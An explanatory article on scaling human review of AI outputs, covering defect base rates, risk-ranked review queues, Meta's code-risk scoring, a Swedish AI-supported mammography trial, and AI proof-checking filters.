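# Scalable human verification of AI outputs

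## Why human checking falls behind AI output

In human verification of AI outputs, a person examines what an AI system has produced, such as a code change, a report or a mathematical proof, and decides whether to accept it. Verification is scalable if the assurance it gives keeps up as the volume of outputs grows, without the number of reviewers having to grow equally fast. The subject draws on AI safety, software engineering and economics. Most of the measurements come from software, where companies log every change and review.

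AI safety researchers call this problem scalable oversight. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, posed it as the problem of how to train an AI system when its true objective takes too much time or effort to evaluate often. Their example was a robot that cleans an office. Its designers want a result that would satisfy the user after a few hours of close inspection, but nobody can inspect for hours after every training run, so the designers rely on signs that are quick to check, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor. In the formal version, an agent acts through many episodes and sees its reward in only a small fraction of them, though its performance in all of them counts. It has to learn which of the easily checked signs predict the true reward, and under what conditions. A company that accepts AI work every day has the same problem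 after training is over, because it can inspect only a few outputs closely but has to decide whether to accept each one.

### Terms and a worked example

An *output* is one unit of AI work that someone can accept or reject. A *defect* is an error serious enough that reviewers should reject the output. The *base rate* is the share of outputs that have a defect before review. The *review budget* is the number of outputs, or the hours of work, that human reviewers can check in a given period. The *detection rate* is the probability that a reviewer who examines a defective output notices the defect.

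Take a team whose AI systems produce 10,000 outputs a week, of which 200 are defective, a base rate of 2%. Its reviewers can check 500 outputs a week, one review each, and their detection rate is 80%. The expected number of defects they remove is

defects removed = reviews × share of reviewed outputs that are defective × detection rate.

If the team picks the 500 outputs at random, about 10 of them (2%) will be defective, and reviewers will remove about 500 × 0.02 × 0.8 = 8. The other 192 defective outputs will go through. If the team could put all 200 defective outputs among the 500, 40% of the reviewed outputs would be defective, and reviewers would remove 500 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 160. They would look at the other 40 but miss the defects.

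Better selection could raise the number of defects removed from 8 to as many as 160, far more than any other change to this team's process. With random selection, twice as many reviewers would remove 16 defects, and the current number of reviewers would remove 10 if they never missed one. To remove 160 with random selection, the team would have to review all 10,000 outputs, twenty times its budget. Perfect targeting is an upper limit that no real method reaches, because the team would have to know which outputs were defective before reviewing them.

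Real teams do not know their base rate either, and it probably varies by agent. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compared how often developers later reverted (undid) changes made by five autonomous coding agents. The odds of a revert were half the baseline for the best agent and 1.31 times the baseline for the worst. A team that uses both agents but keeps one figure for all "AI code" will miss this difference, which should guide its reviewers.

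### Faster review and more efficient review

Reviewers who spend less time on each output can end up removing fewer defects per hour, because the detection rate depends on how long they take. Review can therefore become faster but less efficient, though people often treat speed and efficiency as the same thing.

Suppose the team does 500 reviews a week at 30 minutes each, which takes 250 hours. If reviewers spend 15 minutes on each output instead, they can check 1,000 randomly chosen outputs in the same time, and those will contain 20 defects instead of 10. At a detection rate of 80%, they used to remove 8 defects and would now remove 16. If the shorter reviews lower the detection rate to 40%, they still remove 8. If the rate drops to 25%, they remove only 5, while twice as many outputs carry a human approval. Halving the review time removes more defects only if the detection rate stays above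 half its old level.

Reviewers probably catch fewer defects when they hurry. Some defects, like a missing test or a wrong name, are visible at a glance. Others show only when the reviewer reads the code that a change calls, reruns a calculation, or compares the output with the original request, and a reviewer in a hurry is likely to skip those steps first. A quick look is probably also less informative than it used to be. In *Ignore the Writing*, a position paper on academic peer review, Kostakos (2026) observes that reviewers used to treat clear prose as a proxy for clear thought, which did little harm while writing well took a lot of work. Now a single author can generate more plausible manuscripts in a weekend than a committee can read in a reviewing cycle, and polish no longer separates good work from bad. Kostakos provides no measurements, but the argument applies wherever reviewers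 used to judge care by appearance.

Better selection also changes how long a review should take. If the team could identify its 200 defective outputs, the same 250 hours would allow 75 minutes for each, so faster reviews would gain nothing and slower, more thorough ones would be more efficient.

### The evidence that review is the constraint

Fiona Chen and James Stratton, economists at Harvard University, studied what happened at more than 700 software companies after they introduced coding agents, which write and submit code on their own from an instruction. Their data came from Jellyfish, a company that measures the work of engineering teams, and covered over 700,000 employees from 2021 to March 2026. According to TecnoAndroid's *Agenti AI di programmazione, Harvard*, the economists used direct measures of AI use and activity on GitHub to date each firm's adoption, then compared firms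 before and after adoption with firms that adopted at other times.

Press accounts agree on most of the results. After adopting AI coding agents, companies produced on average 30% more lines of code and 23% more pull requests (proposed changes that colleagues review before merging them into the shared code), according to UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*. The rate at which they completed planned tasks and product features did not change by a statistically significant amount, nor did the size or complexity of those tasks. Hale (2026), in *AI agents are great at writing new code*, reports that average review time rose from 7.03 to 10.48 days, a 49% increase. A summary bullet in the same article applies the 49% to reviewers' comments, but in the body, the increase in comments is 35%. *Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code* reports that review time rose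 by 3.45 days, which matches the two averages.

The days here are counted from the submission of a pull request to its merge, so they include waiting and do not measure how long a reviewer spent on it. Other results suggest that reviewers had more changes to review and more to do on each one. UA.News reports that the share of pull requests for which reviewers demanded corrections nearly doubled, while the share of employees who took part in review rose by only 14%.

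The timing and the longer queue are consistent with review holding back finished software, but the study's outcome measure would also stay flat if the limit lay in design, testing or deployment. Jellyfish listed these possibilities in a post on a preliminary version of the paper, which covered 500 companies, and added that firms might be using AI on low-priority work. In the same post, it reported that pull requests were moving faster, the opposite of the later result. I would not put much weight on the exact size of the slowdown until that reversal is explained.

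A second large study supports the broader point that human work limits the gain from AI. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. The elasticity measures how easily one input can replace the other, and a value well below 1 means that more of one is of little use without more of the other. In the standard production function with constant elasticity and equal weights on the two inputs, an elasticity of 0.25 means that even unlimited AI effort on top of a fixed amount of human effort raises production by at most 26%. The equal weights are an assumption for illustration, but the result has the same order of magnitude as the observed rise in software releases. Agents that work alongside a developer raised lines of code by 741% and pull requests by 65%, as IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually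 make developers more productive?* relays, and releases by 20%. Human effort in this estimate includes testing and release work, so the estimate does not measure the effect of review alone.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 developers at a mid-sized software firm through 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer set engineers the goal of using AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. The firm reached that goal in the tenth month. By then, total pull request volume had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level and the number of reviewers to 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer had doubled.

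| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a substantive human review (at least one written comment) | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

People reviewed more in total even though the shares fell. Since volume tripled, a substantive share of 21% amounts to roughly 1.7 times as many commented pull requests as before, which is not much more than the growth in the number of reviewers. Monthly figures from He and colleagues also show this pattern. The median reviewer wrote comments in about three reviews a month throughout, but gave roughly twice as many silent approvals. Careful attention per person therefore hardly changed, and most of the added load was approved without comment.

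Quality mostly did not suffer on the firm's own measures. Reverts fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. Developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after an AI-written change merged. He and colleagues call the merge rate essentially flat, though a footnote shows it falling from 91% to 85%, which means the share of changes that never merged rose from 9% to 15%. They conclude that there was no sudden drop in quality but say they cannot rule out some harm to it. *Not All Agents Are Equal* similarly finds that review capacity is becoming the bottleneck across open projects, and that the feared build-up of poor code has not appeared on its measures so far.

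These flat lines have two possible explanations. The reviews the company gave up may have been catching few defects, in which case it lost little. Or the code may contain defects that nobody has noticed yet, since a revert happens only after someone finds a problem, and fewer people are now reading closely. Deciding between the two requires the base rate of defects and the detection rate, which merges and reverts don't measure.

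The two settings also show that a shortage of reviewers can have different effects. At the firms in Chen and Stratton's sample, changes waited longer. At the company that He and colleagues studied, managers eventually replaced human review with automated approval for many changes, and merges kept pace. A manager who tracks only delivery speed would notice the delays but not the loss of human review.

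*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, in which 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in software delivery. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, paid for the survey and had an interest in that answer. The replies about the quality of review are more useful. 82% said that developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before it merges, but 58% said they understand the intent of such changes and not every detail, and 11% mostly check that the code runs and passes its tests. The 82% figure is also hard to reconcile with the company logs above, where only about a fifth of pull requests received a written human comment. 68% said that reviewers do not consistently know which changes need deeper scrutiny, which for the team in the example means working much nearer to 8 than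 to 160.

### Will the gap keep growing?

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that the shortage is structural and will get worse. The argument has four steps:

1. The cost to automate a task falls quickly, as computing power and recorded knowledge accumulate.
2. The cost to verify the result cannot fall in the same way, because human time, experience and the delay before consequences appear all put a floor under it.
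3. The range of work that agents can do cheaply therefore outgrows the range that people can afford to check, and the verifiable share of deployment shrinks.
4. A firm that deploys unverified work keeps the gains while much of the risk falls on others, so doing this becomes privately rational.

On this account, work that is cheap to automate and affordable to verify is safe to industrialise. The danger is work that is cheap to automate but too expensive to verify, which the three economists call the Runaway Risk Zone. Their conclusions are theoretical and depend on their assumptions about the two costs. The data from the paper that Murray relays in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify* cover rising benchmark scores, longer tasks and falling employment among young workers in exposed jobs, but not the cost of checking.

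The first premise is broadly true, but "toward zero" overstates it. At the company that He and colleagues studied, spending on one coding tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7 times. Tool spending per pull request therefore rose more than tenfold, to about $19. Some of this increase reflects larger changes and the company's decision not to limit use. The $19 is small next to an engineer's salary, and the total cost per change very likely fell, though not to zero.

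The rest of the argument depends on the second premise, which conflates how many reviews a person can do with how much assurance each review provides. Human time limits the number of reviews, as the steady three commented reviews a month illustrate, but it does not determine the assurance each one provides. In the example, selection alone changes the defects removed per hour by a factor of up to twenty, at the same reading speed. AI systems might also take over part of the checking. *The End of Code Review*, a 2026 position paper at one extreme of the debate, claims that coding agents can displace human inspection. Catalini and colleagues warn that AI checkers share blind spots with the systems they check and create false confidence.

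They also expect the supply of reviewers to shrink. People learn to judge work by first doing routine versions of it, so a firm that automates its entry-level jobs stops training its future reviewers. Murray cites a fall of about 16% in employment among younger workers in roles exposed to AI as an early sign. That figure measures employment rather than reviewing skill, and any loss of skill would take years to show.

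The third step follows if the first two hold and nobody changes how review works. If the team's volume doubles to 20,000 outputs a week with the same base rate and the same 500 reviews, the share people check falls from 5% to 2.5%, and random review still removes 8 defects while 392 go through. The drop in human review from 89% to 68% at the company above is in the predicted direction. However, the theory is about how much people are able to check, and these figures measure only what they did check. The company chose to automate approvals, and a different choice might have kept the figure higher but slowed delivery.

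An example shows when the fourth step is true. Suppose a review costs $50, a randomly chosen output from the team has a 2% chance of containing a defect, and a reviewer has an 80% chance of catching it. On average, a review then prevents 1.6% of the harm one defect would do. If a defect costs the firm $2,000, the review saves it $32 on average, so the firm does better to skip it. If the same defect also costs customers $8,000, the review saves $160 in total and is worth doing. Skipping review is therefore rational for the firm when enough of the harm falls on others, which is why Catalini and colleagues want liability rules that make the firm bear that harm. Skipping is also rational, and harmless, when defects are rare or cheap to repair. Many firms could not tell which case applies to them. Kerner reports that only 22% of respondents to the LeadDev survey said their organisations track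 defects that escape review.

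## Choosing which outputs people should review

A *risk score* estimates the probability that a given output is defective. In the example, using one can help the team remove more defects than random selection (8 a week), though fewer than perfect targeting (160). Suppose the team scores all 10,000 outputs and reviews the 500 with the highest scores, which contain 120 of the 200 defects (60%). At a detection rate of 80%, reviewers remove 96 defects and miss 24. The other 80 are in the 9,500 outputs that nobody reviews. In total, 104 defects go through, compared with 192 under random selection, for the same 250 hours of work.

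*Epistemic Throughput* (2026) models this arrangement formally as a noisy screen that takes few resources to run over a large pool, followed by a small number of accurate checks. The screen can be wrong about many outputs and still be useful if it raises the share of defective outputs among those people read. In the example, that share rises from 2% to 24%.

### From a risk score to a queue

Sorting by risk alone treats a typing error in an internal memo and a wrong dose in a patient leaflet as equally urgent if they are equally likely. To prevent as much harm as possible, the team needs a few more steps:

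1. Estimate the probability that each output is defective.
2. Multiply it by the harm that the defect would do.
3. Multiply the result by the chance that a review would prevent that harm.
4. Divide by the cost of the review.
5. Sort the outputs by the result and review from the top until the budget runs out.

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, write this as

review value = r × c × h / q

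where r is the risk score, h the harm, q the cost of the review, and c a number between 0 and 1 for how easily someone could correct the error from the available evidence. The two outputs below show how the order can change. The market report may stretch a finding from one region to the whole country, and a reviewer would have to reconstruct the analysis to be sure. The sales table may contain a wrong figure, which a reviewer can compare with the source spreadsheet.

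| | Market report | Sales table |
|---|---|---|
| Risk (r) | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Correctability (c) | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Harm (h) | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Review cost (q) | 1 hour | 0.5 hours |
| Review value | $1,200 per hour | $5,400 per hour |

The team should review the sales table first, even though the report is twice as likely to be wrong. The formula only ranks reviews, so the team still has to decide what to do with the report in the meantime. Accepting it because it is hard to check would be a mistake, since it is probably wrong. The team could send it back and ask for the underlying data, or reject it unread, which would mean losing a good report 40% of the time.

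The option to reject outputs also affects what c should mean. Park and colleagues define c by whether the evidence points to one clear correction. A team that can reject an output can prevent the harm without knowing the right answer, so its c is closer to the detection rate for that kind of defect. In the running example, the detection rate is 80% for every output, so c doesn't affect their order.

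The time a review takes depends partly on how much help the reviewer gets. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates staff who check cases in SNAP, the US food assistance programme, before payment. A risk model ranks the cases, and an AI system flags specific items in some of them so that staff can go straight to the possible problem. The simulated staff either check all flagged items first, in order of case risk, and then search the unflagged cases, or follow the risk order for all cases, flagged or not. For the same staff time, the first order generally corrects more payment errors, because a quick check of a moderately risky case can be a better use of time than a full search of a riskier one.

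When some reviews take longer than others, sorting outputs by review value per hour does not always give the best selection. Suppose a reviewer has 10 hours. Output X takes 6 hours to check, and the review would prevent $7,200 of harm, or $1,200 per hour. Outputs Y and Z take 5 hours each and would prevent $5,500 each, or $1,100 per hour. Sorting puts X first, which leaves too little time for Y or Z, so the reviewer prevents $7,200 of harm. Checking Y and Z instead would prevent $11,000. This is an example of the 0-1 knapsack problem, which is to choose whole items that give the most value within a weight limit. The loss from sorting is never more than the value of the first item that doesn't fit, so a team with 250 hours and half-hour reviews can ignore it, but it matters for a team that does a few large audits a year.

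Calculating the value of a review also shows whether the review budget is the right size. In the example, 0.84% of the 9,500 unreviewed outputs are defective. Under the earlier assumptions, each defect causes $10,000 of harm, of which the firm bears $2,000. Reviewing one of these outputs prevents about $67 of harm on average, of which the firm would have borne about $13. A review costs $50, so hiring more reviewers is worthwhile only if the firm also counts its customers' losses.

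### A test of the formula

Park and colleagues built a test of 720 answers from two public datasets, one of questions about financial tables and one of scientific claims with evidence. Half of the answers were wrong. They planted five kinds of errors, from altered numbers to overly broad claims, and wrote the correct answers in a matching style so that a ranking could not succeed by detecting odd phrasing. The budget allowed reviews of 144 answers, or 20%. One review queue ranked the answers by risk score, and the other ranked them by the same score multiplied by estimates of correctability and harm.

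| | Random | Risk only | Review value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers left unreviewed | 0.800 | 0.605 | 0.600 |
| Wrong answers still exposed after repair | 0.911 | 0.881 | 0.716 |

The first-row results could hardly have been different, because even a perfect ranking leaves 60% of the 360 wrong answers unreviewed after 144 reviews, and both queues consisted almost entirely of wrong answers. The second row counts a wrong answer as removed only if a reviewer opened it and the benchmark's rules allowed a definite correction. The risk queue contained about 43 of these repairable errors, and the review-value queue about 102. The review-value queue's advantage was smaller but remained (0.632 against 0.551) when only 5% of the answers were wrong, which is closer to the team's 2%.

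The gain came from prioritizing less severe errors over more severe ones. The review-value queue included nearly all the altered numbers but none of the scope errors, which Park and colleagues had rated twice as harmful. Weighted by harm, the share of errors left unreviewed rose from 0.549 under risk ranking to 0.668 under review-value ranking. If reviewers could reject wrong answers without repairing them, the two queues would have caught almost the same number of errors, and the risk queue would have caught the more severe ones. The benefit of review-value ranking therefore depends on assuming that only repairs count.

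No people reviewed anything in this test. Park and colleagues set the correctability of each error type by hand, and error type also determined which errors were repairable, so the ranking and the outcome were related by design. Adding 0.2 to the two ratings behind correctability eliminated the advantage (0.888 against 0.881). The test does establish that two queues with the same risk score can leave very different errors behind. A real team would have to measure c from its own reviews before relying on the formula.

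### Where risk scores come from

The AI system's own stated confidence is the easiest signal to obtain for choosing what to review. Ranking by confidence did badly in the test by Park and colleagues, leaving 79.3% of wrong answers unreviewed, against 80.0% for random order. In a smaller pilot with 200 answers, the figures were 76.0% and 80.3%. The errors were planted, so a system may recognise its own natural mistakes better than these results suggest. Teams should still check that confidence predicts defects in their own work before using it to rank outputs for review.

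Measuring disagreement between repeated answers takes more computation, because the system has to do the task several times. If it gives the same total for an invoice in nine runs out of ten, the total is more likely to be right than if the runs produce five different figures. Semantic entropy, one method of this kind, groups the answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread across the groups, so two phrasings of one answer do not count as disagreement. The approach suits short answers best, because two correct programs can look different. It also cannot detect a mistake that the system makes every time.

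Reviewers can choose outputs using features of the task, which need no cooperation from the AI system. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) describes a simple statistical model at Meta that used about a dozen features, chosen from almost 100. They included the number of files changed, the author's experience with those files, whether the code belongs to a critical service, and whether earlier incidents involved the same files. Some of these are unavailable for a new project or too sensitive to use. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026) therefore describes a method at Prime Video that uses only characteristics of the code change itself, and flags risky changes for a person to look at without blocking them. Large language models can do worse than simple statistics. Before Abreu and colleagues trained them on past incidents, the two they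 tried caught only 0.58 and 0.65 times as many severe incidents as the simple model when each flagged 5% of changes.

Past failures are a useful signal if the same source produces many similar outputs. Meta's coding agent follows standard instructions called runbooks, and Meta keeps a record for each one. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) report in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* that changes from a runbook can skip human review only if, over the previous 60 days, the runbook caused no production incidents, had few reverts and few rejections by reviewers, and produced enough changes to judge. A clean record is probably weaker evidence once someone replaces the underlying model, because a different system produced those outputs.

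### Betting on what a full check would find

Prediction markets could also help decide which outputs people should review. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as an estimate of the event's probability. *The Verification Bottleneck*, a paper from a 2026 workshop at the machine learning conference ICLR, proposes combining such markets with statistical thresholds and anomaly detection to decide which scientific claims to verify first. An outside signal would be useful partly because current AI finds only 21% of the errors in manuscripts, according to the paper.

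Human researchers have tried a market of this kind. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues had 162 social scientists trade on whether 41 published experiments would replicate, meaning they would give a significant result in the same direction when repeated. The traders knew that the 12 studies with the highest prices, the 12 with the lowest and 2 chosen at random would be repeated. The replication rate was 83% for the top 12 and 33% for the bottom 12. Eight of the bottom 12 failed, while 12 random picks from the 26 repeated studies would have included between 5 and 6 failures on average. The market was informative, but a team that used it to find failures would have found about 1.4 times as many as by chance.

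Paying the traders is difficult because ordinary prediction markets need an outcome that someone outside the market settles at a known date, as Hossain, Andrade and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evidence Markets*. If the team only checks the outputs that the market ranks as risky, bets on the others never settle, and traders have no reason to price them carefully. Holzmeister and colleagues therefore included the 2 random studies and multiplied each payoff by the inverse of the study's chance of selection. In the running example, if the team reserved 50 reviews for random outputs from the 9,550 that it did not select, each of those outputs would have a 1 in 191 chance of being checked, and payoffs would have to be 191 times larger. Most bets would pay nothing, and a few would pay very large sums. Hossain and colleagues propose a market that can settle on evidence that traders submit and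 a language model judges, but then the team has to trust the model.

Markets are also hard to scale. The 162 traders made 4,412 trades to price 41 studies, about 108 per study, and at that rate the team would need over a million trades a week. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) suggests using AI traders, provided designers can prevent manipulation and keep the traders from all thinking alike. The second condition is hard to meet if the traders and the systems they bet on come from the same few models. For now, markets make most sense for a small number of claims that are expensive to check, such as scientific results.

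### Calibration

A risk score is calibrated if it matches the observed frequency of defects, so that about 10% of outputs with a score of 10% are defective. A team needs calibrated scores if it multiplies risk by harm, but if it only sorts outputs by risk, the scores just need to put them in the right order.

Suppose a change to a billing system has a 1% chance of a defect that would cost $10,000, and a change to an internal dashboard has a 50% chance of one that would cost $1,000. The expected harm is $100 for billing and $500 for the dashboard, so people should review the dashboard change first. If the score puts the chances at 20% and 60%, it still correctly ranks the dashboard change as more likely to have a defect, but the estimated harms become $2,000 and $600, and the billing change moves ahead. Doubling every probability would not change the order, because every expected harm would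 double too. The order can go wrong when scores exaggerate small probabilities more than large ones, or use different scales for different AI systems.

To calibrate a score, the team can group past reviewed outputs by score and count the defects in each group. If reviewers found defects in 12 of 400 outputs with scores near 10%, and they catch 80% of defects, about 15 were defective, so the team should treat a score of 10% as a defect probability of a little under 4%. The team has to recalibrate when the AI system changes. Percentile scores, such as the one Adams and colleagues describe, don't need calibration because they only rank outputs against each other. A threshold at the riskiest 5% therefore flags 5% of outputs regardless of how many are defective.

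### Risk scoring of code changes at Meta

Meta has used its Diff Risk Score on real work for several years. The score predicts whether a proposed code change (a "diff" at Meta) will cause a severe incident in production. Abreu and colleagues tested it on historical data by measuring what share of the changes that caused incidents would have been ranked among the riskiest. The table's last column multiplies the simple model's share by the improvement they report for their best language model after training on past incidents.

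| Changes flagged | Incidents caught at random | Simple statistical model | Trained language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riskiest 5% | 5% | 18.7% | about 26% |
| Riskiest 10% | 10% | 27.9% | about 42% |
| Riskiest 50% | 50% | 84.6% | about 89% |

The running example assumes that the top 5% contain 60% of the defects, which is well above these results. At 26%, the team's 500 reviews would cover 52 defects and remove 42. That is less than half of the 96 removed under the 60% assumption, though still about five times as many as random selection would remove. Adams and colleagues later give catching 60% of incident-causing changes by flagging 10% of changes as an example of the score's target. Severe incidents are also a narrow kind of defect. They got past human review and the company noticed them, so the score provides little information about errors that nobody has traced.

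Meta held back a larger share of changes when a defect would do more harm. It held back the riskiest 5% on weekends, when few engineers were available to repair a failure, and the riskiest 50% in periods of very heavy use, such as Black Friday. The risk score also let the company relax older rules that had frozen all changes in sensitive periods. Meta (2025) reports that during a partner event in 2024, engineers released over 10,000 changes that a freeze would have blocked, with "minimal production impact", but it does not quantify that impact.

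A risk ranking is useful only if reviewers act on it. *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, by Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, reports a randomised trial of this at Meta. Over five weeks, the trial took the riskiest 5% of code changes, 15,794 in all, and assigned half an additional expert reviewer. Engineers who tried to release one of these changes without resolving the warning had to give a reason. In the group with the extra reviewer, engineers abandoned 13% more changes than in the control group, reviewers wrote 6% more comments, and 9.6% more changes ended with a score below the high-risk threshold. The time from submission to release was only 0.45% longer.

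Paraspatki and colleagues call these outcomes proxies and did not report incidents. A fall in the score is weak evidence of safety, because an author can rework a change until it scores well without making it safer. Reviewers' active reading time rose by less than 1%, which is surprisingly little for an additional reviewer. The trial shows that a risk warning changes what authors and reviewers do, but it does not show how many defects they prevented.

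At the low-risk end of the ranking, Meta uses the score to decide which changes need no human reviewer. In the system Adams and colleagues describe, the safest 5% of human-written changes qualify by default, but for runbooks with good records the safest 50% do. Qualifying changes must also pass fixed rules and an AI review. The system had reviewed 535,290 changes and released 331,720. Their revert rate was a third of the rate for other changes, and their incident rate was one fiftieth. These ratios mostly reflect selection, since the system releases only changes scored as low-risk. To learn what human review would have added, Meta would have to randomly assign similar low-risk changes to review or no review.

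### The Swedish mammography trial

A randomised trial in medicine comes closer to answering that kind of question, because it followed patients long enough to show what the reduced review missed. In Swedish breast cancer screening, two radiologists normally read each scan. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial, or MASAI, compared this with screening in which AI scores determined the number of radiologists. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, one radiologist read scans with low or intermediate scores and two read those with high scores. The software also gave the radiologists decision support while they read.

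*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the main result of the trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of the two systems between April 2021 and December 2022. The primary outcome was interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors found between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

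| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The first row comes from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, which also reports that reading workload fell by 44%. This figure fits the rule. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, about 90% of scans had only one reader, so the average scan had 1.1 readings instead of 2, a reduction of 45%.

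The difference in interval cancers was not statistically significant (ratio between the groups 0.88, 95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial was designed to show that the new system was at most 20% worse, and it did. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an earlier safety analysis of the first 80,033 women, which found no decline in detection. These results are strong evidence that a risk score can halve the reading of low-risk cases without harm, but weaker evidence that the ranking itself improved detection, because the decision support may have done that.

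The trial differs from the review of AI outputs in several ways. A radiologist still looked at every scan, while the team in the example opens 5% of its outputs. The system that produces the team's outputs might also share blind spots with the scorer, a risk that doesn't arise with scans of women's bodies. Screening is one stable task with a cancer rate that changes slowly, whereas a team's AI systems can change every few months. Finally, a missed cancer usually becomes apparent within a few years, and a doctor records it. Many defects in reports or code are never recorded, so a team that copied the Swedish rule could not easily tell whether it was working.

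### Confident errors

The main objection to any ranking is that the most dangerous defects may be the ones with low scores. An output that is wrong but looks normal gets a low score and no review. In the pilot by Park and colleagues, the language-model verifier put all 17 altered numbers above the cut, but left all 17 scope errors and 14 of the 17 reversed directions (for example, "rose" in place of "fell") below it. In the running example, the 80 defects in the unopened outputs went unreviewed because they scored low. Retraining can make this worse. If the team learns about defects only from outputs it reviewed, retraining adds no information about the kinds of error the score misses, and the team may conclude from their absence in the records that they are rare.

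The usual remedy is to use some of the reviews on outputs chosen at random, so that every output has some chance of being checked. If the team switches 50 of its 500 ranked reviews to random ones, it loses at most about 10 of the 96 defects it removes each week, and probably fewer, because the 50 come from the bottom of the ranked list. The random reviews will find a defect only about once every three weeks. Over several months, however, they can reveal kinds of defect in outputs that the score ranks too low, and they also provide the random sample the team needs to estimate how many defects remain.

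## Using AI checkers to shorten the human queue

A risk score ranks outputs, but people still have to read the ones at the top. An AI checker accepts or rejects each output, and a team can use these decisions in two ways to remove outputs from the human queue.

A *discard filter* rejects bad candidates before an expert sees them. It suits searches where most candidates are wrong, such as attempts to prove an open conjecture, and its main risk is rejecting a rare good candidate. A *release filter* accepts good outputs without human review. It suits routine work where most outputs are sound, such as code changes, and its main risk is accepting a defective output. Because these risks differ, a checker that is useful as a discard filter can be dangerous as a release filter.

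### Reviews per valid result

Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, study discard filters for mathematical proofs. They describe a filter by two rates:

- The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of invalid candidates that the filter rejects.
- The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of valid candidates that it rejects.

*One-sided verification* aims for the highest possible true negative rate (TNR, the share of invalid candidates rejected) while keeping the false negative rate (FNR, the share of valid candidates rejected) below a limit, such as 5%. Overall accuracy would be a misleading target because, if only 5% of candidates are valid, a filter that rejects everything is right 95% of the time but finds no valid candidates.

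If v is the share of candidates that are valid, the average number of candidates that experts review for each valid one they receive is

reviews per valid result = 1 + (1 − v)(1 − TNR) / (v(1 − FNR)).

The 1 is the valid candidate, and the fraction counts the invalid candidates that pass the filter along with it.

Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 candidate proofs, of which 50 are valid (v = 5%). Without a filter, experts read all 1,000, or 20 for each valid proof. A filter with a TNR of 70.4% and an FNR of 5% passes about 281 of the 950 invalid proofs and 47.5 of the 50 valid ones. Experts then read about 329 proofs, or 6.9 for each valid one, but the filter rejects 2 or 3 valid proofs. About 86% of the proofs that pass are still invalid, so releasing them unread would be unsafe.

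The table uses the TNRs that Nie and colleagues measured on problems from the Putnam mathematics competition, with the FNR held to 5%.

| Filter | TNR | Reviews per valid result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20 |
| Voting | 38.4% | 13.3 |
| OSVerify | 70.4% | 6.9 |
| OSVerify with trained validator | 89.6% | 3.1 |

Voting means asking a model 16 times whether the whole solution is correct and rejecting the solution if enough of the answers are negative. Asking 64 times did not help. More votes give a better estimate of how often the model would reject a solution, but they don't help catch an error that the model overlooks nearly every time.

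### How OSVerify works

OSVerify, the method that Nie and colleagues propose, separates the search for errors from the decision about whether they matter:

1. Split the solution into two parts, then split each part again unless it is already a single step. Together with the whole solution, this gives up to seven overlapping pieces.
2. For each piece, ask a model to list possible errors. The model sees the full problem and solution but concentrates on that piece.
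3. Pass each proposed error to a validator, a model that classifies it as not real, minor, or substantial enough to invalidate the solution. Repeat this 16 times per error.
4. Score the solution by the largest share of "substantial" votes that any one error received.
5. Reject the solution if its score reaches a threshold, chosen to keep the FNR within the limit.

Checking a reported error is often easier than finding one. One test solution, about a rectangle divided into smaller rectangles, no three of which share a corner, included the false claim that every cut inside the rectangle runs all the way across. To find this mistake, a reader has to single out that claim from many others and doubt it. Once someone points to it, the reader can refute it by drawing a square whose top half is one rectangle and whose bottom half is two smaller squares, since the cut between the small squares stops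 halfway up. The benchmark originally listed this solution as valid, and Nie and colleagues corrected the label.

One experiment tested the same model, gpt-oss-120b, on judging whole solutions and on judging proposed errors, both for research-level problems. When it judged whole solutions, it rated a randomly chosen invalid solution as more suspect than a randomly chosen valid one 68% of the time. When it judged proposed errors, it ranked a substantial error above a minor or imaginary one 90% of the time. Humans labeled the solutions, but another AI model, GPT-6 Astra, labeled the errors, so the labels might explain part of the difference.

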